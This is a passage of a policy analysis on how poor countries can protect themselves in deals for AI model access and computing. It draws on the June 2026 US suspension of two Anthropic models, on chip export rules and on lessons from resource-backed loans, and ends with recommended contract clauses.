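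Some of the older infrastructure also needed continuing help from abroad. The small dam in Cameroon, for example, still depended on its Chinese contractor for maintenance. But a dam usually deteriorates over months or years, so a government has time to find another engineer.

### Where supply can stop

The American government can refuse an export licence for new chips. Chips already in the host country keep running, but the host can't add to or replace them. Licence policy changes often. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the Commerce Department formally removed most of the system only in November 2026.

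Chips that have arrived still need spare parts and software updates, usually from the company that made them. American officials have kept the option of restricting these too. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips even at sites outside China. Data centres that already held unlicensed chips could keep using and servicing them, but only "until further notice", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

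Many customers reach a model through a cloud account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company can also suspend the customer, for example over an unpaid bill.

A developer can also change its terms. When Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that the change hurt it with customers. A health ministry that could not legally let a foreign company store patient records would have been unable to use the model, even though nobody had cut off its access.

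Finally, the developer's government can order it to stop providing access. One order can cut off every foreign customer at once, including those that have paid in full and followed every rule.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

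On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government cited national security because it feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

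Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the reported weakness as narrow and said other public models could do the same things. The company later tested several weaker models and reported that they could. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

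The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it. Rose, Rinke and Payne reported for Reuters that leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed an exemption for a few "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies. The ban ended without such an exemption.

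On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, but customers of the three big cloud platforms had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there. Mythos 5 remained available only to American organisations.

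The US lifted the controls on the condition that Anthropic look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A foreign customer cannot control whether either happens.

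When customers regained access, Anthropic had also added a stricter filter, which it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) would block harmless requests more often during routine coding. The system sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A host could therefore have its access restored and still not get quite what it had bought.

The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had lost tools without warning. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily. Some may have been using software that switches automatically to the newest model, a risk Greenberg Traurig points out. Most could go back to the model they had used the week before. The suspension showed that access can disappear within hours, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a country would suffer if it lost a model its public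 services had relied on for years.

It is also unclear whether the order was lawful. Export specialists told Reuters that customers use these models remotely and nobody physically exports them, which raised doubts about the Commerce Department's authority. Anthropic obeyed anyway, so a foreign ministry using the models would have had no service while lawyers argued over whether the order was legal.

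### Delays for foreign users of new models

Later restrictions have mostly delayed or limited new models rather than taking away ones already in use. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company got approval for a broad launch twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

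OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing talks with the government. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The White House did not finalise the framework until August. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a de facto licensing system, because a company that saw what happened to Anthropic would find it hard to refuse a request. Conner notes that it is still unclear whether the secret framework restricts sharing with foreign governments.

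Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by 9 September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

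The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had then dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, so the Telegraph is the only source for the reversal.

The institute tests models and does not buy them, so its experience is weak evidence of how a paying customer's contract would hold up. But Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its appeals in June did not get it an exemption. A host with less influence in Washington should not count on diplomacy to restore its service.

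### A rule about the data centre's customers

Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use the controlled chips, so it also binds host countries that are neutral between the United States and China.

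Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. An Nvidia H100 chip scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them, a small fraction of the number in a large AI data centre. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

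The rule also covers chips that the host already has. If a data centre opens with local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for that change of use, even if its present owner had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". A data centre's owner will need more chips within a few years, so this threat matters much more than it would to the owner of a road.

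A further rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has American headquarters and qualifies for an exception. A Malaysian state company therefore needs permission to buy chips that an American cloud company could install in Malaysia after its supplier files a report. A country has more control over chips it owns, but in these five countries choosing to own them also makes it harder to get more.

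The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes such rules, but its announcement of this one, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before. A host that has negotiated security conditions with the Commerce Department may later face new ones written by officials outside the department.

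### What the host still has afterwards

A host's protection depends on what it still has when supply stops. The table is inferred from how each arrangement works and assumes that the host keeps obeying the rules that govern its chips.

| What the host holds | New chip licences stop | The cloud company closes the account | The developer or its government withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chips and an open-weight model | Keeps running, but can't grow or replace chips | No effect | Keeps its copy |
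| Its own chips, with a closed model installed by the developer | Keeps running, but can't grow or replace chips | No effect | Loses the model, but can install an open-weight one |
| Rented chips and an open-weight model | Depends on the provider's stock of chips | Has to find other chips, but keeps its copy | Keeps its copy |
| Only a contract to use a closed model | No immediate effect | Loses access until it finds another route | Loses access at once |

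Owning chips mainly delays the effects of a cutoff. Suppose 5% of a host's chips fail each year and it can't replace them. After five years, it still has 77% of its original capacity. But if the computing a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a neighbour spending the same amount then would get 3.7 times what the host originally bought. The host could still translate documents and answer citizens' questions, but it would struggle to defend its networks against attackers with newer models.

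Holding the weights protects a host country if the developer later decides to withdraw access, but it also makes the host responsible for the model's safety, because the developer can't fix a copy on someone else's machines. A host with only a contract avoids that work but has only the protection the contract promises.

### Whether the power should exist

There is a strong security case for being able to withdraw access to a model. If people find a way to misuse a model for cyberattacks, its developer can repair the version on its own servers or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even when Anthropic objected to the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily,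 provided the government discloses the decision and the courts can review it.

The power to withdraw access may even help some host countries get it. Chinese banks were more willing to lend to risky governments when the banks controlled an account holding oil revenue. The United States may likewise approve a sale to a country it does not fully trust if it can cut off supply later. If it gave up that power, it might approve fewer sales.

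Critics object mainly to how the government has used it. Chatham House argues that restrictions can't fully stop powerful technology from spreading, and that excluding allies and their safety institutes weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. Washington wants a delay so it can secure its own systems, but that delay makes other countries wait to find the flaws in theirs. In June, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to drop the restrictions. They argued that defenders needed the models and that a Chinese rival, Kimi 2.7, was still freely available.

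RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warns that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell abroad. So far, foreign governments have complained more than they have switched suppliers. Some European lawmakers called America's power to withdraw access a "kill switch", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis to warn about relying on one provider. Britain set up its £500 million fund for its own AI developers before the ban. Qatar agreed to buy American chips five months after the suspension.

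Qatar's decision is a poor guide to what buyers of models will do, because no other country could have supplied as many advanced chips, while any government can download an open-weight model. If American companies lose customers because of the suspension, the first to leave will probably be ministries that use models for ordinary office work. Moving to a service hosted in China would only change which government can interrupt access. Downloading an open-weight model would remove that risk, so buyers worried about being cut off have a particular reason to prefer one.

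### Which of the loan record's predictions change

The risk of debt is greater than one would predict from the loans alone. A government that has guaranteed to buy computing might still owe the money while a foreign order blocks its access, unless its contract says otherwise. With a guarantee of $100 million a year, an interruption as long as the one in June would waste about $5 million. The November rule also makes spare capacity harder to resell, since a host may need an American licence to rent it to Chinese customers.

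Secrecy is also likely to do more harm in AI access deals than in infrastructure loans, because a hidden rule about foreign users can determine whether a ministry has a service at all, while a hidden loan term could make a road more expensive.

Vernon's prediction that a host gains bargaining power after construction is much weaker for deals that provide access to a closed model. The investors in Sicomines needed the DRC to renew their licences, but in these deals the host needs its own permission renewed. The prediction still partly applies where a foreign company owns the data centre.

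Providers of model access can cut off a customer, which is another reason to expect them to ask for less collateral than Chinese banks did. This doesn't change what collateral a bank will want for a loan to buy chips or buildings.

Even a bad resource-for-infrastructure deal could leave a country with a working road or dam. A bad AI deal could also leave the host country with working infrastructure, but only the parts it owns.

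Several other predictions hold whether or not access can be withdrawn. A fall in the oil price would strain the finances of a host country that had pledged its exports, and a government could buy more computing than its ministries use. The data centre would employ few people once construction ended.

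## Contract terms that protect the host country

A contract can settle in advance who pays if the oil price falls or a foreign government orders a shutdown, though it can't prevent either.

In the NRGI study, Mihalyi and colleagues advise governments to decide first whether they need a resource-backed loan at all, and then give nine guidelines. Eight are for borrowers: publish the terms, put the loan through the budget, spend it on investments that earn more than they cost, make lenders compete, let repayments fall with the commodity price, keep total debt within safe limits, pledge no rights to resources in the ground, and bring experts to the negotiation. The ninth asks lenders to disclose terms and make sure the borrower can afford the debt.

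The IMF and World Bank accept in *Collateralized Transactions* (2020) that secured borrowing can benefit a developing country. According to a World Bank paper by Mihalyi and colleagues, the guidance discourages such loans when they are very large or secret, or when the money doesn't buy assets that can help repay them. The two institutions restated their findings in *Collateralized Transactions* (2023). Akinwumi Adesina, then president of the African Development Bank, wanted African countries to stop taking resource-backed loans altogether, according to Africanews' *AfDB chief says African countries should put end to natural resource-backed loans* (2024).

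This advice covers the money in an AI access deal but not the supply of a service, so some of the terms below come from other contracts, such as those for cloud computing, gas and electricity. In the table, "tested" means that governments have used the term in deals over natural resources, and "only proposed" means that no public deal is known to contain it.

| Term | Harm it addresses | Record |
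|---|---|---|
| Competing offers | Overpaying | Used in other contracts |
| Independent valuation | Costs hidden in a package | Tested, mostly after signing |
| Parliamentary approval | Promises that legislators never examined | Tested |
| Publication | Hidden terms | Tested |
| Joint negotiation | Providers playing neighbours off against each other | Tested |
| Payments that follow the commodity price | Debt payments that stay high in a slump | Tested |
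| Limits on pledged income and accounts | Too little left for the budget | Tested |
| Cap on guaranteed purchases | Paying for idle machines | Used in other contracts |
| Market-linked computing price | Paying old prices for old chips | Used in other contracts |
| Guarantees recorded as liabilities | Surprise bills | Used in other contracts |
| Reserved capacity and notice | Shortages and sudden withdrawal | Used in other contracts |
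| No payment during a government-ordered cutoff | Paying for nothing | Only proposed |
| Export promise between governments | Cutoffs by the provider's government | Used in other agreements |
| Right to move to another supplier | Lock-in | Used in other contracts |
| Households first, and payment for new power | Blackouts and higher bills | Used in other contracts |
| Limits on data use and training | Loss of control over records | Used in other contracts |
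| Share in resulting products | Supplying data, then paying full price | Used in other contracts |
| Hiring and training duties with penalties | Few local skills | Used in other contracts |

### Before signing

Suppliers compete on price only if they are pricing the same thing, so a government has to specify what it needs, such as a number of users or hours of computing, before the first company offers a package. Open tenders for resource-backed loans are hard to find, so the better evidence comes from electricity. In 2016 Zambia auctioned a solar power contract with help from the World Bank Group, and the winner bid 6.02 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half of what Zambia's utility agreed to pay for power from a Chinese-financed dam. Competition explains only part of the difference, because the auction came with low-cost finance and solar panels produce nothing at night.

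A provider may prefer to sell a package that nobody can compare with other offers. The government can ask for separate prices for the chips, the building and the models, so that companies selling only one of them can bid.

An independent valuer then adds up everything the host gives, including cheap power and tax exemptions, and compares it with what the host gets. The interest rate alone can be misleading. According to an investigation that Mihalyi and colleagues cite, the trader Gunvor lent to the Republic of Congo's oil company at roughly the rate it paid its own bank. Gunvor made its profit on an arrangement fee, commission for selling the oil, currency conversion, and payments from companies that wanted help winning public contracts. The DRC had auditors value the Sicomines works, but only after the mine had been running for years. If a provider objects to showing a valuer its costs,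 the valuer can sign a confidentiality agreement.

Parliamentary approval has a mixed record. Mihalyi and colleagues report that Niger's parliament cancelled a $1 billion oil-backed loan in 2018, five years after the government signed it. Ghana's parliament approved the Sinohydro deal in 2018 even though the country had no bauxite refinery. A vote is more useful if legislators have the valuation and the contract can't take effect without their consent. Providers dislike the delay, but the Kenyan ruling on the health agreement gives them a reason to accept it.

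The contract can let the government publish the whole text except for named technical details. The price, quantity and duration should be public, though a provider that has given one country a discount will resist publishing the price. Resource contracts have moved toward disclosure. Since 2019, the EITI standard has required member countries to disclose payments on resource-backed loans.

Small countries can gain a lot by negotiating together, as eight Pacific island states did with foreign tuna fleets. The fleets used to bargain with each state separately. Under the Nauru Agreement, the states began selling fishing days at a common minimum price, and their combined income rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million by the end of the decade. Higher tuna prices also helped, as did the fact that the fleets could not find as many tuna elsewhere.

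Joint negotiation should work better for data than for land and power, because a company can usually find another site for a data centre. Alberto Lemma of ODI Global told African Business that African countries lose nothing by withholding their data. He said they should bargain through regional trade bodies, because outsiders can easily isolate the weakest countries. AI developers may not mind dealing with a group, and Leicht suggests that governments form consortia of buyers.

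### Terms that limit what the host can owe

The simplest way to make payments follow the commodity price is to fix them as a quantity of the commodity. Mihalyi and colleagues describe a $1 billion loan at 5% interest, repaid with 8,000 barrels of oil a day after five years without payments. At $60 a barrel, the country pays about $175 million a year and finishes in ten years. At $40, it pays $117 million a year for seventeen years. The lower payments cost the country roughly $270 million more in total, because it pays interest for longer, but they leave it more money while the oil price is low.

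Payments can also follow a formula, and in 2018 Chad agreed to one that served it poorly. Its new contract with Glencore raised payments when oil passed a threshold of $53 to $57 a barrel and lowered them only when oil fell below $42. Oil was close to $60 when Chad signed, so the contract already required faster repayments at that price. When oil fell below $42 in 2020, the formula let Chad postpone just 1% of the principal, Mihalyi and colleagues calculate.

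A government can avoid this by setting the two triggers at equal distances from the current price and testing the formula on twenty years of past prices. A provider may refuse because its own costs don't fall with the price of oil. Putting a bank between the government and the provider would be better, since a bank can insure itself against oil prices more cheaply than a chip company can. The 2024 Sicomines terms have the opposite problem, since the DRC receives less money for roads when copper is cheap.

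Limits on pledged income have to be low enough to protect the host country in a bad year. Chad's original contract had limits, but they still let Glencore take most of the oil. Ecuador committed up to 80% of its oil exports, at a discount, to repay its debts. A safer clause would cap the pledge at, say, 15% of the previous year's export income and release everything above that immediately. It would also cap the balance in the lender's account, entitle the host to interest on it, and stop the lender from using the deposit to cover other loans.

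The same clause should exclude valuable assets abroad. Venezuela's state oil company pledged 49.9% of Citgo, its American refining business, for a loan from Rosneft and the rest for a bond. When it struggled to pay, it risked losing Citgo, its most prized foreign asset. Lenders will say that these limits make the loan riskier, and they may offer less money, which would benefit a country about to borrow too much.

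Poor countries may already have a reason to refuse to provide collateral. World Bank loans and many bonds contain a negative pledge clause, in which the borrower promises not to give other lenders security unless it gives the first lender the same. Mihalyi and colleagues point out that a government can use this obligation to resist a new lender's demands. However, some clauses cover only formal legal claims, so they don't apply to an account that a lender controls without such a claim.

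In an AI deal, the most important limit is on how much the host guarantees to buy. The host could guarantee to buy 20% or 30% of a data centre's capacity, with the guarantee shrinking as other customers sign up. It should also have the right to resell what it doesn't use. Ghana sought a limit only after signing its power contracts. In 2019 it announced that it would renegotiate them so that it paid only for the electricity it took, but each generator had to agree. The provider may object that its bank wants guaranteed revenue. If so, the host can ask how much of the capacity the provider expects to sell, and guarantee part of the remainder.

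European gas companies have used contract reviews to get lower prices after the market fell. Their contracts with Russia's Gazprom committed them to buy fixed quantities for decades at prices tied to oil, but allowed a review if the market changed. After gas became much cheaper on the open market, E.ON won a price cut in a 2012 settlement. The following year, a tribunal awarded RWE a refund and tied part of its price to the gas market.

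A compute contract could similarly reset its price every year to what large cloud companies charge for the same chips. In the earlier example of a $100 million annual guarantee, with prices falling 20% a year, this would reduce the ten-year bill from $1 billion to $446 million. The provider will object that it paid for its chips at the start. A fair compromise is to fix the price for the first two or three years, while the provider recovers most of that cost, and then charge the market price. Market prices are harder to measure for compute than for gas, because price indices for chip rental are new and big customers negotiate discounts privately.

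Finally, the finance ministry should record any guarantee as a contingent liability on the day it signs. If it expects customers to cover $60 million of a $100 million guarantee, it should budget for the other $40 million. Chile already values and publishes its revenue guarantees to toll-road companies. Mihalyi and colleagues report that, among the African borrowers in a World Bank assessment of debt reporting, only the DRC covered all types of public body and debt. The provider doesn't have to concede anything for this term, but a state company hoping to keep the guarantee off the government's books may object.

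### How Ukraine replaced a debt with a fund

The minerals agreement that the United States and Ukraine signed on 30 April 2025 began as President Trump's demand that Ukraine repay American aid from the war with Russia in minerals. The United States had given that aid, about $130 billion, as grants.

Sources disagree about how much the first drafts of the U.S.-Ukraine minerals deal demanded from Ukraine. *What to Know About the Signed U.S.-Ukraine Minerals Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the first version called for $500 billion. European Pravda's *US fast-track deal with Ukraine* (2025) says no draft included that figure, though early ones did ask Ukraine to repay past aid through mineral concessions. A February proposal also required Ukraine to return two dollars for every new dollar it received, according to The Kyiv Independent's *What we know about the current US-Ukraine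 minerals deal*.

President Zelensky refused to recognise "even 10 cents of debt" because doing so would set a precedent. He went to Washington on 28 February to sign a later version of the agreement, argued with Trump in front of reporters, and left without signing.

The final text creates a joint investment fund that the two countries manage as equals. Ukraine owes nothing for past aid and keeps ownership of its resources. It pays the fund half of the state's revenue from new oil, gas and mineral projects, and nothing from existing ones. The fund gets $100 million if new licences bring in $200 million in a year, and nothing if no mine opens. Ukraine therefore shares the risk of failure with the United States, whereas Ghana must repay Sinohydro even if its bauxite industry fails.

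The agreement still gives the United States a lot. The Kyiv Independent's *The full text of the US, Ukraine minerals agreement* shows that the value of any new American military aid counts as a contribution to the fund. The American partner can negotiate to buy minerals at market prices, and licence holders can't offer anyone else much better terms. The fund pays no Ukrainian tax. If Ukraine restricts dollar transfers during a currency crisis, it must compensate the fund for any loss. The agreement overrides later Ukrainian laws and has no end date, so Ukraine can leave only if the United States agrees.

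Yaroslav Zhelezniak, an opposition member of parliament, warned that under the agreement Ukraine's budget would lose half of its new resource revenue for many years. The agreement contains no security guarantee, which Ukraine had wanted most. Timothy Ash of Chatham House said the Ukrainians had removed "the worst excesses", but he didn't expect serious investment without security, according to The Kyiv Independent's *A billion-dollar question mark*.

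Investment has been slow. The fund started with $150 million, half from each country (h.ua, *URIF схвалив найбільший пакет інвестицій*, 2026). It made its first investment in March 2026 (US Treasury, *US-Ukraine Fund Approves Energy and Critical Minerals Investments*, 2026). Its first minerals deal followed in October, about $30 million for early exploration with the Ukrainian company BGV Group. The fund's projects then totaled around $70 million (The Straits Times, *US-Ukraine investment fund seals first critical minerals deal*, 2026). A new mine takes about 18 years on average, so it is far too early to say how much Ukraine's half of the revenue will cost it.

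Good geological data probably doesn't explain why Ukraine's terms improved. *What Africa can learn from the US-Ukraine critical minerals deal* (Kitaw and Signé, 2025) says that Ukraine arrived with such data and recommends that African countries prepare in the same way. Preparation is sensible, but CSIS reports that Ukraine's geological maps are 30 to 60 years old and that no modern survey of its rare earths exists.

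A better explanation is that Ukraine was willing to leave without a deal and Trump wanted one. Ukraine also had an obligation that it could not easily give up. It has applied to join the European Union, and earlier drafts might have broken EU rules by favouring American investors. The signed text accommodates Ukraine's EU obligations and requires new talks if they change. The DRC got better Sicomines terms in 2009 for a similar reason, because the original ones endangered its debt relief. A weak government can refuse terms more credibly when they conflict with a law or an earlier agreement.

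A host country could apply the fund's main idea to AI by putting land and a power connection into a joint company that owns the data centre. It would receive a share of the profits without guaranteeing any purchases. No public AI deal with a poor country is known to work this way. A provider that is confident of finding customers might prefer to keep all the profit, and one that expects few would want the host to guarantee purchases.

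### When supply stops

Cloud companies already sell reserved capacity. A host country's contract for it should specify the amount of computing, the minimum quality of the chips and the date by which the provider has to replace them. It should also specify how the provider will divide capacity in a shortage, since a small ministry might otherwise be served last. The provider has to keep the reserved machines free, so it will charge for them even when they are idle. A poor host should therefore reserve only enough for services that can't wait, such as hospitals.

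Model developers commonly announce a model's retirement weeks or months in advance. A host country can write that notice period into its contract and ask for a longer one, perhaps a year for a model that runs a public service. A developer may resist because keeping an old model running ties up chips. Notice helps when a developer decides to retire a model, but it wouldn't have helped in June 2026, when a government order took effect within hours.

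A contract cannot exempt a company from its government's export controls. If the US government ordered an American developer to stop serving a foreign ministry, the developer would almost certainly obey, even if its contract required it to continue. Standard contracts also tend to excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from delivering.

Bangladesh ordered 30 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine from the Serum Institute of India and had received 7 million when India restricted exports in the spring of 2021. The manufacturer had a contract to supply the doses, but it couldn't export them without the Indian government's permission. Deliveries didn't resume until October.

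Compensation is a more workable remedy, because a company can pay money without breaking export rules. The clause should stop all charges on the day access stops, whatever the reason, and require the provider to return prepaid fees within a month. If the host has guaranteed payments of $100 million a year, this would save it about $16 million in a 60-day cutoff. After 60 days, the host should be able to end the contract. The provider would find it hard to justify charging for a service it isn't supplying, but its bank may insist on uninterrupted payments. The provider will resist more strongly if the host also asks it to pay for moving to another supplier. The host could then ask how much the provider would charge to accept that risk, which would give some idea of how likely the provider thinks a cutoff is.

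A cheaper fallback is the right to use the provider's previous model at a lower price. In June Anthropic's other models stayed online, so this right would have kept most services running. The fallback would fail if an order covered the whole company.

Only the provider's government can promise not to cut off supply. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, if Canada or the United States restricted energy exports, it had to let the other keep its recent share of the supply, with exceptions for national security. The agreement that replaced it in 2020 has no such promise. A host could ask for a similar promise for computing, or at least for consultation before a cutoff and a few weeks of continued service for hospitals. The US government would be reluctant to give up the ability to act at once against a dangerous model, so a promise covering older models is the best place to start.

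A host country has very little to enforce if a promise about chip exports is worded as an expectation rather than an obligation. In the Ukraine agreement, Ukraine "shall ensure" that the fund can convert its money into dollars, while the United States only "expresses its expectation" that it would not put certain tariffs on the minerals it buys.

The right to switch providers is easier to get. European Union law has given cloud customers this right since September 2025, and other countries can copy its rules into their contracts. A ministry that switches can't take a closed model with it, but it can take its records, its instructions to the model and the examples it used to adapt the model. The contract should require the provider to hand these over in a standard format and keep the service running during the move. It should also let the host country run other developers' models on any chips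 the country has paid for. Providers sometimes give discounts in exchange for exclusivity, so the host should compare the discount with what it could lose by being unable to switch.

### Power and data

A contract can require a data centre to reduce its electricity use before the utility cuts off households. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires this of large new electricity users during emergencies. Cuts totalling 100 hours would idle the provider's chips for only about 1% of a year, a loss the provider will object to but can reduce by installing batteries or generators for essential work.

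The data centre should also pay for the power stations and lines built to serve it. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Here the data centre gives the guarantee, whereas Microsoft asked Kenya to give one. Connection requests to the utility, AEP Ohio, then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, which suggests that many had been speculative. A poor country with such a rule might lose its only serious applicant, but it would avoid building a power station for a data centre that never opens.

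For data, the contract should list the permitted uses. It should also end the sharing when the payments end, which the American health agreements do not do. Deletion clauses are hard to enforce, so keeping the records in the host country is safer. Britain's OpenSAFELY system already does this for health research by having researchers send their analysis to the records and receive only summary results. A company that wants to train a model may refuse this arrangement because it needs far more than summaries.

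The host should require separate, signed consent before anyone trains a model on its data. Large AI developers already promise business customers not to train on their data by default, so a provider has little reason to refuse. Putting the promise in the contract stops the provider from changing it later through its general terms of service.

If the host consents, it can ask for a share in what the provider makes. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it couldn't afford the vaccines companies made from them. In 2011, countries agreed that manufacturers using such samples would commit to providing benefits, which can include donating or reserving at least 10% of their vaccine output in a pandemic. No influenza pandemic has yet tested those commitments. The equivalent for AI would be free or discounted use of the resulting model in public clinics. The provider may say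 that one country's records contributed little to the model, and it will often be right. A group of countries, or one with records in a language that few models handle well, would have a better case.

### Jobs and training

Kitaw and Signé recommend that every new mining contract include binding clauses on training and technology transfer. A data-centre contract could require local people to hold half of the technical jobs by the third year and specify how many engineers the provider will train. An outside auditor should check the numbers and count trainees only once they have passed an exam or found a job.

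The penalty has to cost the provider more than compliance. If training an engineer costs $30,000 and the fine for not doing so is $10,000, the provider saves money by paying the fine. Withholding a benefit is often easier than collecting a fine. Wisconsin offered the manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory that was supposed to employ 13,000 people. The credits were payable only for actual jobs and investment, so the state refused to pay when Foxconn fell short, and in 2021 the two sides reduced the maximum to $80 million. However, Wisconsin had already spent public money preparing the site, which it couldn't withhold.

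Providers will say they can't find enough qualified people. That may be true in the first few years, so the host should begin by requiring training places and raise the hiring target later. The training requirement can also cover the civil servants who will use the AI.

### A model clause set for a weak host

The table lists eight terms that a poor country should ask for when it buys model access or rents computing power, with the most important first. The country will not get all of them. The first three protect it from debts it can't pay and losses it can't reverse. The other five would save money or build skills, but the country could survive without them.

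| Order | Clause | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host's total liability is limited to one year's fees. It pledges no export income, resource rights or foreign assets. | Offer a deposit of up to three months' fees, for this contract only. |
| 2 | The host pays nothing for any day without service, including after a government order. The provider returns prepaid fees within 30 days. | Pay monthly in arrears, so that there is little to return. |
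| 3 | The provider uses the host's data only to deliver the service. Training requires separate written consent. | Keep sensitive records out of the system. |
| 4 | The contract takes effect after parliament approves it and the government publishes it. | Withhold technical details, but never the price, quantity or duration. |
| 5 | The host may leave with 90 days' notice, take its data and use other suppliers. | Accept a one-year term with no automatic renewal. |
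| 6 | If the provider withdraws a model, the host may use the previous one at a lower price. | Keep an open-weight model ready for essential services. |
| 7 | The price follows the market each year and never rises by more than 5%. | Accept a fixed price for one year. |
| 8 | The provider trains an agreed number of staff, and the host withholds part of the fee until they pass a test. | Buy the training from someone else. |

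A host that also provides a site for a data centre should add household priority in power shortages immediately after the third clause. It should put the fourth clause into national law before talks begin, so that its negotiators cannot trade it away.
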